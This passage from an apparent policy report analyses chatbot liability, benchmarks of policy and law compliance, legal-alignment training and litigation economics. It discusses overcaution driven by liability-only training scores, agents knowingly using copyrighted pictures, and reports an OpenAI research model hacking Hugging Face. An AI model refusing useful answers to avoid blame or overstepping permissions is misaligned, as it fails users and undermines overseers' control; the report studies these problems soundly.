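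A company could respond to the states' main accusation by making its chatbot safer or by advertising its safety less. Changing the advertising is far cheaper. If the company did only that, families would benefit from no longer seeing the exaggerated claims, but the chatbot would behave as before.

### What developers write about legal risk

Developers' published behaviour rules show how far they want a model itself to consider liability. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec listed protecting OpenAI "from legal and reputational harm" among the company's goals. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. In it, the company asks Claude to weigh "legal, financial, and reputational harms to Anthropic" that Claude's own conduct could cause, but otherwise to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when informing or advising people.

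Both documents address unauthorised promises only through broader rules. The constitution compares Claude to a conscientious professional and includes the standard of "staying within the scope of what you've been asked and authorized to do". Since September 2025 the Model Spec has had a section on keeping autonomous work within an agreed scope. Either rule would bar the clothes shop's chatbot from inventing a 30% discount, provided the model identifies granting discounts as outside its authority.

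Their rules on a deployer's instructions matter more for the coat. Under the constitution, Claude should follow an unusual instruction if there is "plausibly a legitimate business reason" for it, even an unstated one. A shop can therefore stop Claude from discussing competitors or refunds. But it cannot turn Claude against its customers, and Claude should refuse to help with "violating consumer protection laws." Claude should also tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere. The Model Spec's hard rule against illegal conduct likewise overrides a business's instructions.

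Suppose the shop's system prompt contains the sentence "Sale items cannot be returned." That policy can be lawful in many American states, but it is wrong for most online purchases in the European Union, where the 14-day right to cancel also covers sale items. A model that repeats the sentence to a customer in Berlin misstates the customer's rights while following a reasonable-looking instruction. To avoid this, it would need information about where the customer lives and would have to detect that the shop's policy conflicts with the law there.

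### Testing whether an agent follows company policy

Developers test customer-service agents mostly on whether they follow the company's rules. The best-known test is tau-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues at the software company Sierra published in 2024. A language model plays a customer with a request, such as changing a flight. The agent receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of bookings. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the correct final state and checks whether the agent gave the customer the required facts.

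The researchers also measured consistency by repeating each task. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would complete the same task eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.43). In the original experiments, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and it completed fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks in all eight attempts.

Scores then rose quickly. A 2025 successor, tau2-bench, added a telecoms setting in which the customer also has to act, for example by restarting a phone. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced by newer models, had completed about 98% of the telecoms tasks and 89% of the retail ones. A further version, tau-Knowledge, requires the agent to find the relevant rules among roughly 700 bank documents. When Sierra's researchers published it in early 2026, the best models completed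 only about a quarter of its tasks. That setting is closer to the problem in *Moffatt*, where the correct policy existed but the chatbot did not state it.

A perfect score on tau2-bench would not show that an agent's statements are lawful. Under the benchmark's policy for a fictional airline, the agent must not compensate an ordinary member who flies economy without travel insurance. If a real airline tested its agent against this policy, the agent could pass by telling such a passenger that no compensation was due for a cancelled flight from Paris. European law often entitles that passenger to a fixed sum, whatever their membership status.

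The scoring method also misses false statements that don't affect the database. Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed the refund rule without changing any booking. A tau-bench agent that made the same false statement in an otherwise correct conversation could leave the database in the right state and receive full marks. A better test for such errors would extract every statement about price, refunds or rights and check it against the company's policy and the law where the customer lives.

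Fixed answer keys can also penalise a solution that the rules allow. Anthropic described a tau2-bench task in which a customer wanted to change a basic economy ticket. The policy forbade this, so the expected response was to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the policy let the customer upgrade to another cabin and then change the upgraded ticket. The benchmark marked this helpful answer as a failure.

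### Trade bodies, insurers and contracts

A small shop is unlikely to read a judgment or a benchmark paper. It is more likely to get a checklist from a trade body, a question from its insurer or a contract from its software supplier.

In Germany, one such checklist comes from the Wettbewerbszentrale, a business association that monitors unfair competition and has more than 1,000 companies and over 700 associations and chambers among its members. Its guide to labelling AI content, *Kennzeichnung KI-generierter Inhalte* (version of 29 July 2026), summarises five recent German rulings, including those on Aesthetify, Google's overviews and Grok. Based on the general trend, it advises companies to set narrow limits for chatbots and check regularly that they keep to them. The association can sue companies over unfair practices, so its members have a reason to take the advice seriously.

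A de facto specification needs this kind of rule extraction, but here it loses most of the detail. The guide does not specify which limits a clinic should set or how often to check them. It also includes the Berlin perfume case, which Google won, without explaining what a company could learn from the difference. The advice on labelling is much more precise because it comes from the EU's AI Act. The guide suggests a notice such as "You are chatting with an AI assistant" at the start of a conversation. It advises against "AI-supported" because that could also describe a human employee using AI.

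Insurers influence deployers through what they refuse to cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms, including defamation, when they arise from generative AI. If a bakery's policy includes this exclusion and its chatbot gives false allergy advice, the bakery may have to compensate an injured customer with its own money. The exclusion gives the bakery a stronger financial reason to prevent such errors than it would have with cover, but no guidance on what to correct.

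A policy that covers AI errors can be more instructive. In 2025 Armilla, an insurance start-up, began offering one through Lloyd's of London. According to the *Financial Times*, it could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from, say, 95% to 85%. The insurer has to measure the accuracy beforehand, so the deployer gets a test result it might never have had otherwise. But if a chatbot was only 85% accurate from the start, there would be no drop to insure, and its ordinary mistakes might not be covered.

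Contracts between developers and deployers usually make the deployer bear the loss when a system makes a mistake. The standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic have made customers responsible for checking output and capped most claims at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a shop that pays 100 dollars a month could recover at most about 1,200 dollars from the developer, however much its chatbot's mistakes cost. A larger deployer could negotiate for advance notice of model updates, access to test results and a deadline for correcting reported faults. With these terms, a ruling against the deployer would also affect the developer, which can change the model.

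### Avoiding liability without becoming more accurate

Critics of this litigation fear that companies will learn to produce fewer statements that someone can sue over, without making their statements more accurate or safer. In one small example, a filter on the word "Facharzt" stopped Aesthetify's chatbot from making false claims, but probably blocked true ones too. Longer disclaimers shift responsibility to the reader and leave the answer unchanged. A shop can also prevent errors about refunds by telling its chatbot to refuse every question about them, but customers then lose that service.

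The free-speech organisation FIRE made a broader version of this criticism in *Garcia*, warning in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), a submission from an outside party, that liability would push developers to remove ideas that litigants dislike. Conway's distinction between design and expression partly answers this, because a company can add age checks without censoring any idea. Character.AI's ban on teenagers is a change of this kind. But *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports criticism that the ban left the underlying design unchanged. Adults still talk to the same kind of characters, and some have become isolated or delusional.

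A crude repair can still be the right one. Suppose the clothes shop's chatbot answers 1,000 refund questions a year and gets 2% of them wrong, and each error costs someone 100 dollars on average, for a total of 2,000 dollars a year. Showing every customer a link to the correct refund page costs the shop almost nothing and takes each customer perhaps a minute, or about 17 hours in total. A carefully tested answering system for 20,000 dollars would be a poor investment. The linked page is also more accurate than the chatbot, so in this case the same change informs customers and helps the shop avoid liability.

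A similar argument can be made for the ban on teenagers. If a company cannot reliably distinguish a harmless role-play from one that is deepening a child's crisis, excluding all children may be better than waiting for a detector that works. The ban also shuts out teenagers who used the app safely, and their loss is hard to measure. Duffy notes that at least one online safety organisation has advised against companion chatbots for anyone under 18, so the company was not alone in its view of the risk.

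The criticism is strongest when avoiding liability becomes a target in training. Suppose a developer gives a customer-service model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for passing the question to an employee and −*c* for a false answer. A model that is correct with probability *p* should answer when *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, or *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 9 points, it should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. But if the developer cares only about lawsuits and gives no points for correct answers, the model scores best by never answering. Court rulings encourage the second scoring system because nobody sues over a useful answer that a chatbot withheld, unless withholding it caused harm.

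Refusing to talk about suicide can cause harm, so a refusal should not get a neutral score. Anthropic's constitution warns against training Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, including those where this does not serve the person. Claude might generalise from that rule and come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person".

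In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI used a more suitable measure, comparing the model's replies with behaviour that mental health experts had helped to define. On a difficult set of conversations about self-harm and suicide, the share of replies that met the standard rose from 77% to 91%. The improvement concerned the quality of the replies as well as whether the model refused. The remaining 9% would still give a claimant's lawyer ample evidence, so a developer concerned only with legal exposure might prefer a model that ended every such conversation.

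## Training AI systems on legal rules and precedents

The companies in the lawsuits over chatbots had reason to think about what a case might cost them. Legal alignment instead builds law into the AI system itself, and Kolt and colleagues describe three ways to do it:

- *Following legal rules.* The system obeys the rules that would apply to a person doing the same task. An agent that builds a website, for example, checks the licence of every picture.
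- *Borrowing methods of interpretation.* The system uses lawyers' techniques to make sense of its own instructions. Suppose a system prompt says only "respect privacy", and a user wants to know who runs an anonymous account. The system would consider similar past cases and the purpose of the instruction.
- *Using legal concepts as a design model.* Engineers copy a structure that lawyers developed for people. An assistant that handles someone's money would stay within its authority, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when its instructions are unclear, as a human agent must.

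The clothes shop's chatbot could use all three. It would not mislead customers about refunds, it would read an instruction such as "be generous with returns" in light of its purpose, and it would forward requests for discounts that it has no authority to grant.

Kolt and colleagues treat the law as only a "lower bound" on how an AI system should behave. A chatbot could lawfully flatter a customer into buying a coat that doesn't fit. They also warn against making systems follow the law too strictly, since people accept some breaches, such as speeding in a medical emergency. A developer has to decide which areas of law the system should follow, which country's law applies, how literally the system should read it, and how reliably it must comply. Kolt and colleagues stress that designing a system to follow the law does not excuse its developer or user when harm occurs.

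### Looking up the nearest case

A system can use precedents without retraining. The developer stores past cases with their decisions. Software converts the text of each new case into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the embeddings of texts with similar meanings. It then retrieves the stored cases with the nearest embeddings, and the model identifies which of them are truly comparable and follows their decisions.

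*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) tested this method on online comments, not lawsuits. The work was first posted in 2023, and the published results come from GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed. In one task, people or the model decided whether to keep or remove a comment on a Reddit forum, and the moderators' actual decision counted as correct. In the other, they rated the toxicity of a social media post from 1 to 5, and the average rating from a particular group of people counted as correct. The experiment covered three forums and two such groups, with 95 human participants.

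For each decision, the software retrieved the 15 most similar earlier cases. The participant or the model marked each as a precedent or inapplicable, and the software derived the decision from the precedents. For comparison, other participants and the same model worked from written rules, such as the forum's guidelines.

In four of the five groups, precedents raised people's accuracy by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points and the model's by 20.8 to 32.9 points. In the fifth, a forum where users ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, neither improvement was statistically significant. Chen and Zhang suspect that the two methods were harder to tell apart there because the forum's moderators tolerated doubtful comments.

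Reading the precedents was not enough to produce the gain. Participants also gave their own verdicts after reviewing the old cases, and were free to depart from them. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on written rules. The opposite happened in the quarrel forum, where free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than rule-based ones. Chen and Zhang could not test free verdicts on the model because the cases did not all fit into one prompt, which is much less of a limit for newer models.

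The experiment gave precedents an advantage, because a forum's past decisions are good evidence of what its moderators will do next, while its published guidelines may not match their practice. The human test was also small, and the result for the coronavirus forum rests on a single batch of ten comments. A company that wanted to apply the method to chatbot rulings would find only a handful, from different courts, so a search for the 15 nearest would return almost all of them, relevant or not.

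Later researchers used cases to train a model as well as to guide it while it answers. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) builds on deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written safety rules before they reply. The researchers added cases, which were again examples of safe and unsafe behaviour rather than court judgments, and trained models to reason from them using reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The trained models gave fewer harmful answers and also refused fewer harmless requests.

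### Models as judges

The legal scholar Caputo (2026) offers a theory of why cases might help. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay written mostly in 2024, compares an AI model to a judge. Both have general rules and a stock of past examples, and both have to extend them to situations nobody foresaw. For the model, the training data serves as precedent.

Caputo pairs two theories of law with two methods of training AI. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a judge should find the interpretations that fit earlier decisions and then choose the one that shows the law in its best moral light. This resembles Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which one model ranks another's answers against written principles. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein held that law develops largely through analogies between particular cases, on which people can often agree even when they disagree about principles. This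 resembles the case-based methods.

Caputo recommends combining principles with precedents. People would choose the principles and then decide sample cases to show what each principle means. "Be fair about refunds", for instance, could mean compensating a customer whom a shop's chatbot misled, or treating all customers alike. A set of decided cases would show the model which meaning the shop intended.

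The main difficulty is that an example doesn't show which of its features matter. Caputo cites the philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who imagined a father taking off his hat in church to teach his son how to behave. The boy can't tell whether it matters which hand his father used. *Moffatt* involved an airline, a death in the family, a refund, a chatbot and a link to the correct policy. If a model trained on the case treated the link as the problem, it would wrongly learn to stop linking to policies.

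Sunstein accepted that analogies need some theory of relevant similarity, but replied that judges who reason from grand principles are even less constrained. Caputo answers that principles determine which features are relevant, while cases give the principles content. That is plausible, but somebody still has to write the principle that determines which similarities count. Courts also have a safeguard that models lack by default. A judge who chooses a bad analogy must publish reasons, and a higher court can overturn the decision. A chatbot can repeat the same bad analogy in a thousand conversations before anyone at the company notices.

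### Agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving legal duties to future AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. In high-stakes settings, especially in government, the law would require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. The article calls agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". O'Keefe and colleagues think language models can already read statutes and judgments, so there is no need to translate a few laws into computer code, as earlier scholars mostly imagined. In hard cases, an agent could consult a lawyer.

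The proposal draws on ordinary agency law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) recounts that this law developed on the assumption that human agents must obey the law themselves, which keeps employers from profiting by having someone else do the harm. An AI agent that simply obeys its user removes this check, and the threat of prison does not deter software. Lawsuits are a weak substitute in government because officials often have immunity.

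One participant in an online debate about an earlier version, *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, objected that an AI that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. This is true only if the AI follows the preferences of people in general, because an agent loyal to a swindler would help with the swindle.

A more serious objection is that automatic obedience comes close to perfect enforcement. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which summarises discussions among more than forty scholars, uses traffic law as its example. People often resent perfect enforcement even of traffic rules they approve of. Legislators may also have written a rule without expecting anyone to apply it in every case. A bookkeeping agent would be useless to a shop if it stopped work until every trivial labelling breach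 had been corrected.

The workshop report concludes that there are probably many laws that agents should not obey perfectly. Somebody would have to decide which breaches an agent may overlook, and whether it should read a law by its wording or its purpose. Legislators and courts normally make such choices, but developers would end up making many of them. The objection is weakest for serious crimes by a government's agents, where O'Keefe and colleagues most want their rule to apply, because few people would want those agents to have any leeway.

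### Whether agents obey the law now

Two recent benchmarks test whether agents break the law while doing ordinary work. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) asked 11 models to choose pictures for a commercial website, merchandise and an investor presentation. The models chose from 100 public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service and 100 similar-looking ones from a commercial picture library. Each file carried a copyright notice that the agent could read with a simple tool, and every task could be completed using only the public-domain photographs. The researchers also gave equivalent tasks to 176 people without legal training.

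The table shows how often people and three of the models chose a protected picture, averaged over the three tasks.

| | No mention of copyright | Told to respect copyright | Told to hurry | Told to hurry and not worry about licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36% | 2% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38% | 11% | 40% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 43% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | 25% | 54% | 66% |

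Half of the pictures were protected, so an agent that ignored licences would have chosen a protected one about half the time. Without a reminder, Llama 4 Scout did no better than this, and Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 11 models, did only somewhat better. A reminder helped every model but helped people more. All the models date from December 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Telling the agent not to worry about licences made the four models with downloadable weights worse and the seven proprietary ones better. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of licences, even a dismissive one, may have made the proprietary models more careful.

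The researchers also read the records of 100 failures. In about 45 of them, the agent never opened the copyright notice. In about 25, it read the notice and used the picture anyway, sometimes because it assumed the user had bought a licence for anything in the project folder. The agent recognised the risk and put the user's wishes first in only about 10. Most of the failures look more like carelessness than disobedience, so a deployer could prevent many of them with software that rejects any picture without a suitable notice.

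*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gives agents harmless requests and checks whether their actions break European Union law. It tests single actions, not long chains of them. In the worst category, agents used the necessary tool in only about 30% of trials after the researchers altered the requests, and the researchers had to discard the rest. *EU-Agent-Bench* still concludes that current training falls short of the legal reliability agents need.

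Copyright-Bench has a clear answer for every picture, because the notice shows whether the shop may use it. A customer-service chatbot also has to handle disputes in which the facts are uncertain, and there it would need to apply a court's reasoning to a situation the court never considered.

### A refund rule that the chatbot cannot find

Suppose the clothes shop gives its chatbot the holdings of two cases, meaning the legal points that decided them:

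- *Digilandmall*: A contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. Deliberately avoiding the truth counts as knowing.
- *Moffatt*: A company must take reasonable care that its chatbot's statements are accurate, and customers need not check one part of its website against another.

A customer writes, "Your site says sale items can go back within 60 days, so I'd like to return my coat." The chatbot searches the shop's documents and finds no 60-day rule, only a general returns page that does not mention sale items.

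Embeddings are better at finding similar stories than similar legal questions. A search for similar wording would probably rank *Moffatt* first, because it also involves a customer, a website and a refund. It might miss *Digilandmall*, a case about cheap printers in which one side's knowledge of the other's mistake mattered, as it could here.

*Moffatt* counts against answering either "Yes, you can return it" or "We have no such rule", because the documents support neither. A customer given the first answer might pay to post the coat back. The second could be wrong because the rule, though missing from the documents the chatbot can read, might appear in an old email, an earlier chat or a page that the shop has since changed. The chatbot also shouldn't blame the customer for not checking the returns page. It should describe what it searched, ask where the customer saw the rule and pass the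 question to an employee.

*Digilandmall* is relevant if the customer has not bought the coat yet and writes, "I'll take it, since I have 60 days to return it." The roles are reversed here because the buyer may be the one who is mistaken. If the shop knows the customer is wrong and takes the order without saying so, the customer could argue that there was no contract, provided a court considers the right to return the coat fundamental. The chatbot should therefore raise the problem before it accepts payment. It could say, "I can't find a 60-day rule for sale items, so I can't confirm it. Where did you see it? I've asked a colleague to check, and I suggest waiting for the answer before you order."

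The two precedents do not settle much beyond this:

| Open question | Why the precedents do not answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the 60-day rule ever exist? | In *Moffatt*, the tribunal had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and knew the airline's policy |
| Does the chatbot's doubt count as the shop's knowledge? | In *Digilandmall*, the judges examined what people knew |
| Is the customer inventing the rule? | *Digilandmall* denies a knowing party the benefit of a mistake, but the judges had chat logs and cross-examination to establish knowledge |
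| How soon must an employee reply? | Neither case turned on the speed of a reply |
| Should the shop refund 200 dollars out of goodwill? | This is a business decision, not a legal one |

Legislation could also make the question unnecessary. If the customer had bought the coat online last week, for example, the European Union's 14-day right to cancel would usually let them return it.

A sensible employee would probably give a similar reply without reading either case. The precedents are most useful for explaining why the chatbot should not take a shortcut, such as treating a failed search as proof that the rule does not exist.

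### Why a judgment is a poor training example

Precedents written for AI systems are very different from real ones. For *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 33 questions that people might ask an AI about the law, many of them from a Reddit forum. In six workshops, they asked 20 legal experts what would change how an AI should reply. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sold its users' data. The experts wanted to know, among other things, where the company operated, whether children played its games and whether its advertisers also collected data.

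GPT-4 then wrote new versions of the question that differed in one such fact. The researchers plan to have members of the public rate five kinds of reply to each version, including a refusal, a follow-up question and a detailed answer. Each finished entry will contain a situation, several possible replies and a rating for each. By comparing entries that differ in one fact, a model can learn which facts change the ratings.

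A court judgment decides who bears a loss, and the result can depend on evidence or legal arguments unrelated to the quality of the system's reply. If a developer labelled every disputed answer "acceptable" when the company won and "unacceptable" when it lost, ChatGPT's false story about Mark Walters, which its only reader disbelieved, would count as acceptable because OpenAI won. So would the Chinese app's invented university campus. Paddy Power's misleading jackpot wheel might have too, if the company had raised its malfunction clause in time. The model would be trained on labels that depended on how skilled the lawyers were and how lucky the people harmed were.

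Judges' reasons are better training material than the results of their cases. However, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues note research showing that judges often deliberately leave part of their reasoning out of their opinions.

A lawyer could turn *Moffatt* into a better example by keeping the facts as they stood before the false answer, leaving out the airline's failure to file its tariff, and writing two or three good replies. Further versions could vary one fact at a time, such as whether the passenger has already travelled or whether the policy page is missing. Other experts could then rate the replies, as in Feng and colleagues' method.

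The result would probably train a chatbot well, but it would include good replies that the tribunal never approved. This weakens Kolt and colleagues' main reason for using law, which is that it comes from public institutions with democratic legitimacy and not from a private company. The more an editor has to add before a judgment can guide behaviour, the more the developer is writing its own specification. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing each edited case beside the original judgment, so outsiders could see which parts came from the court.

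## How late the rulings come and which disputes never reach one

A developer can turn a judgment into training examples only after a court has written it. That usually takes more than a year, and most disputes about automated systems end before a judgment.

### From the error to the ruling

The table counts months from the error, except in the printer case, where it counts from the night the six friends placed their orders. *Case Note*, a summary in the *Digital Evidence and Electronic Signature Law Review*, gives the date of the printer appeal, which came exactly two years after the orders.

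| Dispute | Date of the event | First decision | Appeal decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer prices (*Digilandmall*) | 13 January 2003 | 12 April 2004 (15 months) | 13 January 2005 (24 months) |
| Ether trades (*Quoine*) | 19 April 2017 | 14 March 2019 (23 months) | 24 February 2020 (34 months) |
| Airline refund (*Moffatt*) | 11 November 2022 | 14 February 2024 (15 months) | None |
| Doctors' titles (Hamm) | 3 April 2025 | 12 May 2026 (13 months) | Appeal allowed, no decision known |
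| Invented campus (Hangzhou) | 29 June 2025 | December 2025 (6 months at most) | Neither side appealed |

Some disputes take much longer. Corrine Durber waited more than four years for a ruling on Paddy Power's jackpot wheel.

Judges' work accounts for only a small part of the delay. According to the Singapore International Commercial Court, B2C2 sued 29 days after the trades. The parties then spent 18 months exchanging documents, statements and expert reports before the trial. The court gave judgment less than four months after the trial opened, and the appeal added 11 months.

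Developers replace their models much faster than that. OpenAI released at least ten general-purpose models in 2025 and 2026, not counting its separate reasoning and coding models:

| Model | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 |
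| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 |

The last three dates come from Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) and Riley's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (2026). Releases were about ten weeks apart on average. Six of these models appeared between the chat about the two doctors and the judgment in Hamm. OpenAI let businesses build on GPT-4.5 for less than five months, which is shorter than any delay in the first table.

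A late ruling can still be useful if newer models keep the old fault, for instance because they read the same outdated returns page. It is most likely to be useless when it concerns a weakness specific to one model, such as agreeing with whatever the user assumes.

### The threat of a lawsuit works faster

Companies come under pressure long before a court rules. In the Hamm case, the warning letter came a week after the false answers, and Aesthetify switched its chatbot off at once. On 23 April 2025 the company reported that it had fixed the problem. The court served the lawsuit on the company in June and ruled 384 days after that report.

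In *Moffatt*, an ordinary complaint prompted Air Canada to write about updating its chatbot a year before the ruling. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's message came three days after Moffatt emailed a screenshot of the chatbot's answer.

A company may also act before anyone sues. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's internal research models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Thurrott reports that OpenAI promised in August to reassess how it develops new models, and released GPT-6 Astra with additional safeguards in September. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face incident and other alleged cyberattacks. OpenAI may have acted earlier because it expected lawsuits, feared bad publicity or was alarmed by what its model had done.

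*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that legal sanctions work because people learn the law, act, suffer the consequences and behave differently next time. An AI agent has no money or liberty to lose, and developers do not systematically retrain models on the legal consequences of the models' actions. A penalty after the event therefore has no demonstrated effect on the agent's next act. The paper proposes software that would check each act against the laws and court decisions in force at that moment.

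The Hamm case shows that feedback can reach a system through its deployer, which changed its chatbot within three weeks. That is acceptable for a clinic's website but far too slow for a trading program. Prices on Quoine's exchange went from normal to 10 bitcoin per ether in 21 minutes. The proposed software could apply an existing rule in time to stop a trade at that price, but it could not supply a rule that no court or legislator had made yet.

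Fewer people also learn from a threat than from a ruling. The warning letter went to one clinic and described one fault. Other clinics had little chance of hearing about the fault until the court published its reasons 13 months later.

### Why most disputes never reach a judge

Few grievances of any kind end up in court. In *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (1981), Richard Miller and Austin Sarat analysed a survey of American households about problems involving at least $1,000. Of every 1,000 grievances, 718 led to a complaint to the other side, 449 met with resistance, and only about 50 led to a court filing.

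Nobody appears to have made a similar count for AI systems, but rulings are rare. The Wettbewerbszentrale's guide of July 2026 covered only five German rulings, and no court appears to have decided any of the lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT.

The most obvious reason disputes never reach a ruling is that the losses are small. A customer who loses 40 dollars because of a chatbot's mistake won't pay a lawyer to recover it. Moffatt's case went ahead because the tribunal was cheap and so informal that neither side used a lawyer. Even so, Moffatt had to spend more than a year pursuing a claim worth less than C$900.

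The printer case shows how the size of a loss affects who sues. The six friends who sued were 0.8% of the buyers the Singapore High Court counted. They ordered an average of 268 printers each, while the other 778 buyers ordered about three each. The leading judgment on mistaken web prices therefore concerns buyers very unlike the typical customer.

Larger claims often settle. George Priest and Benjamin Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, explain why the settled claims differ from the ones that courts decide. Let *J* be the amount at stake, *a* the claimant's estimate of the chance of winning, *b* the company's estimate of the same chance, and *K* what both sides together would save by avoiding a trial. If they care only about money, they will go to trial only when

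(*a* − *b*) × *J* > *K*.

Suppose a claim is worth 10,000 dollars and a trial would cost each side 2,000. If both sides think the claimant has a 90% chance of winning, the claimant does better by settling for anything above 7,000 dollars, and the company does better by paying anything below 11,000. They would go to trial only if the claimant's estimate of that chance exceeded the company's by more than 40 percentage points. A gap that wide is most likely when the law or the facts are uncertain, so the claims that reach a judge tend to be doubtful ones rather than clearly strong or weak ones.

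Under this theory, a deployer learns little from how many cases companies have won. If courts became stricter, claimants would demand larger settlements, and the share of trials that companies lose might hardly change. Judges' reasons are still useful, because a doubtful case shows where the legal boundary lies better than an obvious one does.

*Moffatt* fits the theory badly. The claim looks strong in hindsight, but Moffatt did not accept the C$200 coupon that Air Canada offered to settle it. If the airline had offered C$700 in cash, the dispute might have ended without the best-known ruling on chatbots.

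Priest and Klein's simplest model assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake. Marc Galanter (1974) had already challenged that assumption in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, which distinguishes people who go to court once from organisations that go repeatedly. A passenger wants a refund, but an airline with thousands of passengers also cares about the rule a court might announce. It can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight those likely to produce a favourable precedent. It also writes the contract its customers accept.

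If losing one 10,000-dollar claim would encourage 50 similar ones, a company has up to 510,000 dollars at stake and should be willing to settle for much more than the claim is worth. If it settled the strong claims and fought the weak ones, the published rulings would make its conduct look better than it was. Mark Walters's weak case against OpenAI, which the company fought and won, fits this pattern, as does the settlement in *Garcia*. But OpenAI is also fighting the much more sympathetic claim of Adam Raine's parents, so companies do not always follow this strategy.

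Consumer associations can also choose to bring the cases they are likely to win. The association in the Hamm case chose well-known doctors, a simple factual question and an answer that the company admitted was false. It could afford to sue even though no patient had lost money.

Contracts also keep disputes out of court. Many American companies, including OpenAI, have required consumers to take disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker rules, usually without publishing reasons. In 2011 the US Supreme Court upheld arbitration clauses that also prevent customers from bringing class actions, often the only affordable way to pursue small losses. A Texas mother told a Senate committee in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to force her family's case into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at 15. By her account, those terms limited the company's liability to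 100 dollars, although the company denied relying on that limit.

Such a clause does not bind people who never accepted it. The solar company that sued Google in Minnesota did not have to accept any terms before customers read a false statement about it. This may be one reason defamation is so prominent among American lawsuits over false AI statements, although misled customers are probably more common than defamed companies.

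### What an error costs the deployer

A deployer that cares only about money will take a precaution only if it costs less than the claims it prevents. In the calculation below, one figure comes from *Moffatt* and the rest are assumptions for an imaginary airline.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund answers a year | 1,000 | Assumed |
| Passengers who rely on one and lose money | 100 | Assumed |
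| Chance that a wrong answer leads to a successful claim | 1 in 1,000 | Assumed |
| Payment for each claim | C$812 | *Moffatt* |
| Staff time for each claim | C$1,200 | Assumed |

The airline can expect one successful claim a year, which would cost it C$2,012. If each of the 100 passengers lost as much as Moffatt did, together they would lose about C$65,000. Suppose a better chatbot costs C$10,000 a year and prevents all of these errors. It would save the passengers more than six times its price but leave the airline about C$8,000 worse off.

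The airline might even profit from the errors. The Civil Resolution Tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have taken the flights at the full fare. A passenger who books because of a false promise and never claims the refund pays C$650.88 more than the promised price. With 99 such passengers, the airline would keep about C$64,000 that it would have owed had it honoured the chatbot's answers. The damages alone gave Air Canada no reason to correct the chatbot quickly. There is no sign that the airline reasoned this way, and its quick reply about updating the chatbot suggests that it did not.

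Publicity can reverse the result. Newspapers around the world reported *Moffatt*. If one successful claim in 20 became news and cost the imaginary airline C$500,000 in lost bookings, that would add C$25,000 to its expected annual bill, more than enough to justify the better chatbot. Under these assumptions, the chatbot is worth buying if a news story costs the airline more than about C$160,000. The decision depends mainly on the cost of a news story, which airlines can only guess, and a small company that no journalist would write about has much less to fear.

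Under an injunction, the penalty no longer depends on a customer's loss. Suppose a clinic's chatbot gives a forbidden answer 20 times a year, someone reports one in 20 of these answers, and the court fines the clinic 10,000 euros for each one reported. The expected cost is 10,000 euros a year, or 250,000 at the maximum fine that the court in Hamm threatened. A well-tested filter would lower this cost even if an occasional false answer still got through, because the court can fine only culpable breaches.

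### The case for slow courts

The first benefit of delay is that judges learn what happened. B2C2 tried to win its case against Quoine without a trial, but the court refused in December 2017. After the trial, the judge, Simon Thorley, noted in his judgment that the facts were "somewhat different from the facts as they appeared" at that earlier stage, because the parties had since produced more documents and expert reports. The trial also brought out details such as the disabled error message, which would help another exchange avoid the same failure.

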